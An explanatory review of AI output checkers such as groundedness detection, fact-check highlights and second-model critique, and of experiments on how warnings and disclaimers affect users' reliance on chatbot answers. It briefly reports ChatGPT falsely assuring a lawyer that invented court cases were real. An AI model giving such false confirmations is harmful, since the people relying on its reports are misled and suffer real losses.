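# How warnings and suggested corrections in AI output auditing tools affect user behaviour

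## What an auditing tool does and how its effect on users is measured

An AI output auditing tool, or checker, is software that examines individual answers from an AI system and reports possible faults to the user. Its findings may appear as coloured highlights, verdicts such as "unsupported", links to sources or corrected text. Developers build checkers because AI systems write fluent answers that are sometimes false, and a general notice that AI can make mistakes does not identify which answers are false. How much a checker helps depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones and on how people respond to its findings.

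Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documents a checking service that developers build into their own applications. In one example, a customer asks a support chatbot for the current interest rate, and the chatbot answers that it is 5%. The service compares this answer with a document the developer supplied, which reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." It marks the 5% as ungrounded, meaning that the source does not support it, and returns a replacement sentence that gives the rate as 4.5%.

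The developer decides what the customer sees. The application could underline the 5%, show both figures or swap one for the other without comment. If the flag and the replacement both appear, the customer can take the new figure, keep the old one, open the source document, ask the chatbot again or telephone the company. The corrected sentence omits the date given in the source, so a customer who reads only the correction has no hint that the figure may be out of date.

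Google's Gemini has offered ordinary chatbot users a related feature. According to an October 2024 copy of Google's help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, users can ask the app to double-check a response. The app then highlights statements in green where Google Search found similar content, and in orange where it found different content or nothing relevant. The colour alone therefore does not tell the user whether the search contradicted an orange statement or found nothing relevant.

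### The audit step

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes the use of a generative system as a cycle. The user writes a prompt, the system generates a response, often with a warning that it may contain errors, and the user then audits the response by checking it against what they intended. A satisfied user stops there, while one who finds a mistake, meaning any part of the response that does not match their intent, repairs it by hand or tries another prompt. Sometimes the audit shows that the request itself was wrong, as when a bank customer wants the rate on a savings account but asks only for "the interest rate". The paper introduced the term "co-audit" for any tool-assisted version of the audit step.

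That definition is broad enough to include ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool that splits a generated calculation into intermediate columns, describes each in plain language and leaves most of the judging to the user. A checker in the narrower sense, like the one in the interest-rate case, issues its own finding. The software may or may not use AI, and it does not have to be as rigorous as a formal proof. Gordon and colleagues therefore warn that people can rely too much on the checker as well as on the answer.

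They give three reasons why people need this help. Developers have not managed to stop AI systems from making mistakes. The mistakes also follow unfamiliar patterns. People know roughly what a careless or partisan colleague leaves out of a summary, but that knowledge is a poor guide to a text with no motive behind it. Finally, a user who finds a fault still has to decide whether to rephrase the request, correct the output or stop using the system for that task.

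Co-audit differs from an algorithmic audit, in which an organisation checks whether it creates and deploys an AI system in line with its own ethical standards. It also differs from benchmark testing, which scores a model over a set of questions. Both assess general properties of a system, so a chatbot can pass an algorithmic audit and score well on a benchmark but still give this customer the wrong rate.

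### From doubt to decision

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three of the points at which a flag can affect a user. Skepticism is the user's recognition that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check succeeds. Reliance is how much the answer, or the checker's verdict on it, shapes the user's final decision.

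Doubting an output doesn't always lead a user to check it, and checking doesn't always lead to a better decision. A customer may doubt the 5% but have no time to look further. Another may drop the figure as soon as a flag appears, so that reliance changes without any verification. A check can also go wrong. Gordon and colleagues describe a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a court filing and then asked the same program whether the cases it cited were real. It falsely answered that they were, he filed the document, and a judge fined him.

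Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly observed whether and how people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers each person saw were right and three were wrong. A button opened a Google search, participants could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. The study did not include an auditing tool, so its results show only how people check answers without one.

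Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened at least one non-AI page on every question, and 63 never opened one. People were not detectably more or less likely to open such a page when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. The number of non-AI pages they visited also did not predict whether they ended up with the right answer.

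The choice of questions explains part of this. The researchers picked topics on which sources conflict, and for each question they made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in search results. One question was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The right answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries also ranked above Colombia. A participant who doubted the chatbot and looked up the answer could therefore find it confirmed and stay wrong. Checking probably helps more when sources agree. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who opened the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension.

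### Why a study needs right answers as well as wrong ones

Over-reliance means following a wrong answer or verdict, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. A study that shows participants only wrong answers can detect over-reliance but not under-reliance.

Testing a warning only on wrong answers can hide the harm it does when answers are right. For example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users who see no warning accept 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. They make 740 correct decisions by accepting 720 right answers and rejecting 20 wrong ones. If a warning makes them reject every answer, over-reliance (the share of wrong answers they accept) falls from 80% to zero, but correct decisions fall from 740 to 100.

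The data from Yazan and colleagues show a milder version of the same problem. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot, a rough measure of skepticism. When the chatbot was wrong, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a correct final answer. When the chatbot was right, it was associated with about a fifth of the odds. (Both figures are calculated from the coefficients in the paper's statistical models.) With all answers pooled, only a small negative association remained. Participants gave the ratings after making their decisions, and some may have rated a question difficult because they had already found a page that contradicted the chatbot, so the figures don't prove that skepticism caused their choices. They do show that the relationship between skepticism and accuracy depends heavily on which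 answers a study includes.

Researchers have measured over-reliance on AI more often than under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, of which 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Yet under-reliance can be the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people in question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show which error hurt the teams more.

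That second figure depends on knowing what people thought before they saw the advice. If a customer already believed that the rate was 5%, agreeing with the chatbot doesn't show that it influenced them. Most of the experiments in the review therefore ask for a first decision, show the AI's advice and then allow a revision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first decision to follow wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong first decision despite correct advice. The method suits auditing tools because a researcher can record what users decide after the AI's answer and again after the checker's verdict.

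### Misses and false alarms

Checkers make two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty output that the checker does not flag, and a false alarm is a sound output that it flags. If a checker reviews the same 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, it makes 30 misses and 90 false alarms.

| | Checker flags it | Checker does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
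| Answer is wrong | 70 (correct flags) | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Answer is right | 90 (false alarms) | 810 (correct passes) | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags only 10% of the right answers, but right answers are so much more common that 90 of its 160 flags are false alarms. Only about 44% of flagged answers are wrong. A clean result (no flag after a check) lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to about 3.6% (30 of 840).

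A user who follows every verdict from the checker accepts 30 wrong answers, compared with 100 for a user who ignores it and accepts everything. However, the first user also rejects 90 right answers, and so makes 880 correct decisions to the second user's 900. Which result is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A user who instead checked all 160 flagged answers, and judged each one correctly, would reject the 70 wrong ones, keep the 90 right ones and make 970 correct decisions.

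The user now has two pieces of advice, the AI's answer and the tool's verdict on it, and can over-rely or under-rely on each. Someone who rejects a right answer after a false alarm under-relies on the answer and over-relies on the verdict. Someone who keeps a wrong answer despite a correct flag over-relies on the answer and under-relies on the verdict. If the tool misses an error and the user accepts the answer, the user over-relies on both.

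The share of flags that are correct depends on how many answers are wrong as much as on the quality of the checker. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same checker would raise 400 flags, and 350 of them (87.5%) would be correct. Experiments often include far more errors than the one in ten assumed here so that they have enough errors to study. Participants who follow the flags in such a test therefore appear to make better decisions than they would with a chatbot that is usually right.

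Real checkers can do worse than the constructed one. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) tested a language model as judge of a system that turns questions about road-crash data into database queries. Of 297 outputs, 242 were right and 55 wrong. The judge accepted 225 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones, for 17 false alarms and a miss rate of 60%. Its objections went back to the system for revision, so the result is not evidence about human users. The judge also ran on a small model, Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, so the result is little evidence about stronger checkers.

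All these counts require someone who knows which answers are wrong. The checker in the interest-rate case can only compare the chatbot's answer with its source document. If the rate had risen to 5% after July 2024, the chatbot was right, the flag was a false alarm and the replacement introduced an error.

### What studies record

Some experiments measure only users' opinions. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a fact-checking feature that highlights supporting data in blue and inconsistencies in red. Participants rated how accurate ten statements seemed, four of which contained errors. Such a rating comes close to measuring skepticism, but participants did not have to act on it. Ratings of trust, confidence and satisfaction are even further removed from behaviour. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT rated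 their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. The researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data.

Clicks, page visits, edits and final decisions count as behaviour. Clicks and visits are evidence that users tried to verify an answer. Logs record them more accurately than users remember them, but can't show whether someone read the page they opened. Reliance is measured by what people do with the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the usual measures: how often people accept the advice, how often they switch to it from an earlier answer and, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards it. A customer who first guesses 4%, sees advice of 5% and settles on 4.5% has moved half the distance. To tell whether the move was a good one, the researcher also needs to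 know whether the advice was right. The final decision also doesn't show how the user reached it, since a user who rejects a flagged answer may have checked it or may have just followed the warning.

Most of these measures come from tasks that have one correct answer and let users only accept or reject the advice, which Raees and Papangelis list as a gap in the field. Much of what people ask chatbots to do doesn't fit this format. For example, a user might keep two paragraphs of a drafted letter, delete a third and correct a figure in the fourth. To judge whether that user over-relied or under-relied on the output, a researcher has to go through the letter claim by claim.

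## How tools reach a verdict and show it to the user

Most checkers automatically split a text into claims and judge each one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe one such fact-checking assistant, which they built at Google DeepMind. It checks Gemini's answers one sentence at a time against evidence from the web.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose Gemini writes, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 400 metres tall." The assistant divides the sentence into two claims, one about the date and one about the height. It searches for reputable pages on each claim, selects useful quotations, writes out its reasoning and rates the claim. Then it rates the sentence as a whole. The date is right but the tower is about 330 metres tall, so the sentence should be rated inaccurate. Someone who sees only the overall rating can't tell which claim is wrong.

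A language model may reach different verdicts when it repeats the same check, so the assistant runs the check 50 times. A program discards any run that doesn't follow the required format. The most common rating among the remaining runs becomes the verdict, and the share of those runs that gave it becomes the confidence. If 40 runs remain and 30 of them rate the sentence inaccurate, the verdict is "inaccurate" with a confidence of 75%.

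Jain and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already labelled, and its verdict matched the label for 87.7% of them. It was less accurate when its confidence figure was low. On the 280 sentences where that figure was 62% or lower, accuracy was 60.5%, which was worse than people managed on the same sentences without help. Accuracy on the rest works out at about 92%.

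Even the more confident verdicts were wrong about one time in 13. All 50 runs use the same model and search engine, so they can all find the same misleading page. For example, Yazan and colleagues' question about plant biodiversity could produce a wrong verdict with very high confidence, because a prominent list supported the wrong country.

The 87.7% accuracy figure also doesn't show how well the assistant tells a false statement from one for which it found no evidence. The rating scale has separate labels for inaccurate, unsupported and disputed sentences, but the researchers counted all three as inaccurate when scoring. The difference matters to users, who might delete a false statement but look further for a source for an unsupported one.

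Some checkers don't use sources. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions methods that sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unreliability. Such a method can catch a date that changes from one answer to the next, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### What the products show

Gemini's double-check feature ran only when the user asked for it. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design examples, describes how the feature showed progress messages such as "Evaluating Gemini's statements", then green and orange highlights with a pop-up to explain them. According to a March 2026 copy of Google's help page, a statement had no highlight if there was too little information to evaluate it or if it wasn't meant as a factual claim. The feature also skipped code and some tables.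 Text without a highlight had therefore not passed a check, although a user could easily assume that it had.

Gemini's double-check feature offered no corrections. Users could click a highlighted statement to see what the search had found, but the page linked to a green statement was not necessarily one Gemini had used to write its answer. By October 2026, Google's help page, now titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covered only source links. Google appears to have withdrawn the double-check, so users would have to compare the response with the linked pages themselves.

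The Microsoft service from the interest-rate example, part of Azure AI Content Safety, classifies text as grounded or ungrounded. Its fast mode returns only this result, while its reasoning mode also explains each flagged passage. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the reasoning mode for development and debugging. Users of a live application may therefore see a flag without an explanation because the service never produced one.

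The service's correction option has been in preview since September 2024, when the Microsoft blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced it as "fostering greater trust" in generative AI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company cautioned that the tool brings answers into line with the source documents but does not guarantee that they are accurate. If a source is out of date, as in the interest-rate example, the tool could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one. Microsoft also lists less manual review among the benefits, so in some uses nobody will compare the corrected text with the original.

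Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, suit subjects with firm rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of parental leave. A developer uploads a staff handbook, and the software turns it into logical rules, including one that makes full-time employees eligible after more than 12 months. An employee tells a chatbot that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. Several language models translate this exchange into the terms of the rules, and a mathematical solver tests whether the chatbot's answer follows from the rules.

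The solver's result is right if the translation is right, but the translation may be wrong. The service's confidence score is the share of the translating models that interpret the text the same way, so it is not the probability that the answer is true.

The service has seven possible results:

| Result | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules | Show the answer |
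| Invalid | The answer contradicts the rules | Block or rewrite it |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false, depending on a condition that nobody stated | Add the condition, ask the user or attach a caveat |
| Impossible | The user's statements, or the rules themselves, conflict | Look for the contradiction |
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about what the text means | Ask the user or improve the definitions |
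| Too complex | The text exceeds what the service can process | Shorten the text or simplify the rules |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches nothing in the rules | Add the missing concepts or treat the text as off-topic |

The developer receives these results and decides what the user sees. If the application follows the advice, an employee may see only the rewritten version of an invalid answer. A valid result can also cover less than it appears to. In an example from AWS, someone claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no term for a fake note, the claim may pass. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the user learns this only if the application displays it.

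Other products use one AI model to review another. Microsoft's Researcher, an assistant in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports, has a mode called Critique. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, OpenAI's GPT writes the report, and Anthropic's Claude then checks and improves it. Critique is the default where an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models. The user receives the revised report instead of a verdict on the draft.

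Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* describes Researcher's Model Council mode, which gives the user two full reports from different models and a cover letter on where they agree and differ. In August 2026 Microsoft still limited this mode to customers in its early-access programme. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a feature with the same name that puts a question to three models. Castellano's *What is Model Council?* explains that another model then combines their outputs into one answer that shows where they agree and differ. Seeing a disagreement gives the user a specific point to look up, but the models may also agree only because they share a mistake.

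| Tool | What it reports | What the user sees | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini double-check (March 2026) | Similar content found; different or no content found; not evaluated | Green, orange or no highlight, with links where available | None |
| Azure groundedness detection | Grounded or ungrounded | Whatever the developer displays | Optional; the application can insert it silently |
| Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks | Seven results | Whatever the developer displays | The application can have the answer rewritten |
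| Researcher with Critique | No separate verdict | The revised report | Already in the text |
| Researcher with Model Council | Agreement and disagreement | Two reports and a cover letter | None |

None of the makers' documents reports a test of whether these displays lead users to check more or decide better.

### Which faults checkers miss

Early results for AI checkers were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had GPT-4 check plans for stacking blocks, and it approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models catch some kinds of fault much more reliably, but they still often fail to notice when something is missing.

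Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in explanations of moral judgments, each about a picture and a short text. A faulty explanation contradicted itself, invented a detail or left out a step the argument needed. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looked for the faults. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the inventions, but only 30–68% of the omissions. Human participants found 39% of the omissions, so readers are unlikely to catch the ones a checker misses.

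Repeating the check helped little. When the researchers ran it five times on a smaller set, it identified the contradictions every time, but 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five runs. A majority vote like the one in the DeepMind assistant would also have missed those omissions.

The checker's instructions made more difference. When asked generally to find errors, the checker caught 31% of the omissions, and when the prompt listed the types of fault, it caught 79%. With either prompt, it flagged 20% of the sound explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but the checker then flagged half of the sound explanations. If 100 of 1,000 explanations contained an omission and the rest were sound, switching from the list of faults to the omission prompt would catch 11 more omissions and add 270 false alarms.

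These rates come from an unusual task with artificial faults. Park and colleagues treat the models' results as a minimum, since better instructions can improve them, and note that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. But missing warnings and conditions are likely to be missed by any checker that splits an answer into claims, because it judges only what the answer contains. Amazon's "satisfiable" result partly avoids this problem because the rules list the conditions on which an answer depends. The service can detect that nobody mentioned the employee's length of service if the handbook makes it a condition.

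Song found a similar weakness when AI reviewed software-related work. The study used 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song lists results by type of error for four review set-ups. In those, a single AI review found 35–58% of the factual errors but only 14–21% of the places where a needed function was missing.

Across the study's ten set-ups, reviewers found an average of 20% to 40% of the planted errors. Of the problems they reported, 65% to 79% didn't match a planted error. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, since some of those reports may describe real defects that nobody had planted. The reviewers' severity labels were of limited use for sorting the reports. Reviewers from a different model family labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but they also gave those labels to 55% of the findings that counted as false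 alarms.

### When a second model helps

A second model may help because a model reviewing its own work may repeat the mistakes it made when writing. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the material, then compared reviews by Claude with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One review by Claude in a fresh conversation plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude in fresh conversations.

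That result may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. On the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The cheapest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Testing a different model from the same company as the writer might have helped to separate the two explanations, but every outside reviewer in the study came from another company.

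The conversation in which the review took place also seemed to matter. Song scored each set-up on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A second pass by Claude in the conversation where it had written the work scored significantly lower than a review in a new conversation. Asking the same chat to "check again" is closer to the lower-scoring set-up.

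The best reviewer may depend on the material too. On the combined score, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

A second model also makes its own errors. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool connected with the model that wrote the work as nonexistent. A checker can thus flag a correct statement because its training data did not cover the subject. Different models also often make the same mistake. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

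Song's figures should be read with some caution because the study is a single-author preprint, all the material was in Korean, and a program decided which findings matched the planted errors. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output needed to confirm them. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

Microsoft's evidence for Critique, the review step in Researcher, is a benchmark score. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes the company's claim that Researcher now scores 13.8% higher on DRACO, a test of AI research reports. According to TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes*, the comparison was with a Perplexity system that used Claude Opus 4.6. A fair test of Critique would compare Researcher with and without it on the same questions.

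### When the tool rewrites the answer

A tool that rewrites what it flags can repair a wrong answer or damage a right one. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) measured the net effect in mathematics. Its checker reads a model's working as the model writes it and tests each equation numerically. When the two sides don't match, the checker deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a note that the line is incorrect, often with the two values that disagree. The model then has to redo the step without being given the solution.

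The researchers tried this with three fairly small models on 2,700 problems, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the strongest model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the next and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. It rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points on answers where the checker found a fault and hardly changed on the others. The checker tests equations on their own, so it can't detect that a model has misread the problem or chosen the wrong method.

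These are net gains, so they don't show how many right answers the interruptions made wrong. The strongest model gained about 56 correct answers per 1,000. The checker could have produced this gain by fixing 56 wrong answers and making no right ones wrong, or by fixing 100 and making 44 wrong.

Without interruptions, the strongest model got about 38% of its answers wrong, but the same test would have flagged a step in at least 53% of all its answers. So at least 15% of the answers contained a flagged step and were still correct. Either the flag was a false alarm or the model recovered from the error by itself, so an interruption could not have improved the final answer but could have made it wrong.

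Correction is also easier in mathematics because the checker can compare two numbers. In ordinary prose, the evidence for a correction is often another model's assessment or a document that may be out of date. Elimelech and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback failed to improve and sometimes did worse. Neither Microsoft's documentation for its correction feature nor AWS's for its rewriting loop reports how often the changes fix errors or introduce new ones.

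Such a rate would need to include both the wrong answers that rewriting repairs and the right ones it spoils. The imaginary checker from the earlier table flagged 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones. If an application rewrote all 160, repairing half of the wrong answers and spoiling half of the right ones, users would gain 35 correct answers and lose 45. If the application showed each rewrite beside the original, users would at least have a chance to keep the 45.

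## General warnings that an AI can be wrong

ChatGPT shows the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Many other chatbots show a similar one. These notices don't require a checker and are the same for every answer. In the interest-rate example, the customer would see the notice whether the chatbot gave the wrong figure of 5% or the right figure of 4.5%.

A general warning can improve decisions only if the user can work out which answers to doubt. A customer who half remembers that rates have dropped below 5% may reconsider the chatbot's answer after reading the warning, while one who knows nothing about rates can look the figure up or trust all of the chatbot's answers a little less. Trusting every answer less reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Of the four main experiments on these warnings, only one compared people's reactions to answers known to be true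 and those known to be false.

### When people judge answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, wrote three versions of each answer: a true one, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. For example, one true answer gave a colour as white, while the minor fabrication changed it to a "pale violet hue" and the major one to "a brilliant shade of neon green". Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind. For 212 participants, every answer carried the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

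| Answer | Mean rating out of 5, no warning | Mean rating, with warning | Rated inaccurate, no warning | Rated inaccurate, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | not reported | not reported |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of fabrication but not of the true answers. Based on the test that Nahar and colleagues report (p = .671), the average rating of the true answers probably fell by no more than about a tenth of a point, if at all. This is the best evidence that a general warning can make people more discerning rather than just more suspicious.

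The same sentence appeared on every answer, so the difference must have come from the participants. Even without the warning, they rated the fabrications lower than the true answers, and the warning may have encouraged them to act on doubts they already had. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the warning worked because their participants, who tended to be educated and used to technology, were better than most people at telling true from false. The fabrications may also have been easier to spot than ordinary AI errors. The model wrote them on request, and some contained giveaways such as the word "surprisingly" or a reference to a secret kept by space agencies.

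The gains were small. Even with the warning, participants did not rate 68% of the minor fabrications as inaccurate, although they rated some of these "unsure". Two-thirds of the answers in the study were false, a much higher share than most chatbot users would see. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained a subtle error, the warning would help people spot six or seven more of those errors. But if it also made people doubt one more in every hundred correct answers, they would wrongly doubt nine more, and a study of this size could easily miss a change that small.

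Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The warning raised the percentage of answers they disliked from 26.6% to 30.8%, but had no detectable effect on how many they liked or shared. The lack of a detectable effect on sharing may be partly because participants shared few answers of any kind. Those who rated a false answer as less accurate did tend to share it less.

### When people use answers

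General warnings appear less effective when people are doing something other than rating accuracy. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Students who saw ChatGPT's standard notice, prominently displayed, switched 15.9% of the time, and students who didn't see it switched 15.3% of the time.

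The paper's title claims more than this result can support. The confidence interval is wide enough that the notice could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the feedback contained no clear error for a careful student to catch. The experiment therefore shows how willing students were to take advice, but not whether the notice helped them reject bad advice. The students were fairly unwilling to take advice, scoring 0.15 on the researchers' measure of how far people move towards it, about half the average in earlier studies. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that students trusted ChatGPT so little to begin with that a warning could hardly reduce their trust.

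Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same notice on a one-sided article by ChatGPT 3.5 in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first of two experiments, with 603 people, those who read the article agreed more with statements such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society" than those who read an unrelated article. Adding the notice after the article made no detectable difference to this agreement. The data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one.

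Another group read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts before reading the article. These participants trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced their views on economics just as much. A second experiment with 620 people used a longer explanation and a new article full of invented experts and statistics. The explanation again lowered trust, but its effect on people's views was too small to distinguish from chance.

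A 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction told participants that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading, and summarised the objections to the theory. It did not do significantly better than the explanation in a direct comparison. Only participants who received both ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who never read the misleading arguments. The experiments did not include accurate AI text, so they can't show whether lower trust in AI would also have led people to reject good information. Participants also read a finished article instead of talking to a chatbot.

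The only positive result in a practical task comes from a classroom study. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 students on a Canadian university database course access to a tutor built on GPT-4 in spring 2024. Students first answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, each of the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check it, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

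The tutor often explained this question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, even though they became more confident in them. Those who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer parts of their answers, but this could easily be due to chance. They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words rather than 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because the disclaimer prompted them to explain their problem more fully.

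Bo and colleagues conclude that the disclaimers improved performance, but the result is only promising. The tutor's help tended to lower scores on this question, so anything that made students use the tutor less would have looked beneficial. The same disclaimer might have lowered their scores on a question the tutor explained well. The instruction to add a disclaimer was also part of the tutor's general instructions, so it may have changed the rest of the tutor's replies.

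In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures covered. All 18 studies in the review's summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Only three of the 18 tested a general warning, and according to the table, all three measured only reliance. Two are the studies by Kıyak and colleagues and by Spearing and colleagues. The third compared a disclaimer with highlighting and found that the disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

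This makes the failures hard to interpret. A medical student who ignored the notice, one who doubted the feedback but had no way to check it, and one who thought the feedback over and agreed with it would look the same in the results. There is weak evidence that the notice had some effect before the final decision. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not seen it (p = 0.059). The review's verdict may also be slightly too harsh, because it does not cite the two more favourable studies, the experiment by Nahar and colleagues and the classroom test.

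### Why the results differ

The task may explain part of the difference. Nahar and colleagues asked everyone to rate accuracy 18 times, so participants who read the warning could use it immediately. The medical students were thinking about a diagnosis, and the readers of the economics article were told the study was about how people process information on current affairs. However, the students with the database tutor also had a practical task, and the disclaimer still seemed to help them. No experiment has tested the same warning on the same answers with and without asking participants to judge accuracy.

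The difficulty of detecting the errors fits the results better. People can often recognise a neon-green fabrication from general knowledge, and the database students had lecture notes and could question the tutor. By contrast, the medical cases had no clear error to find, and few readers could have refuted the economics article unaided. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their explanation lowered trust but not influence partly because readers became warier of AI but still didn't know what was wrong with the argument. Looking things up doesn't always help, since web pages may repeat the chatbot's mistake, as they did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

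Another possibility is that people already know AI can be wrong when they see a general warning. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust in AI language models. But a reminder may still be useful to people who are already sceptical. The students in the database course initially rated their trust in chatbot answers at 3.15 out of 7, and the disclaimer may have helped them.

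Knowing that an AI can be wrong is not enough to catch its errors, though. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose AI advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was sound. Trained doctors were therefore still vulnerable to AI errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

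There is little evidence that placement matters. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small text at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top or not at all. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. This measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for the banner. In a much larger experiment on labels about flattery, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a basic AI disclosure that stayed above the chat throughout did not detectably change how people saw the chatbot.

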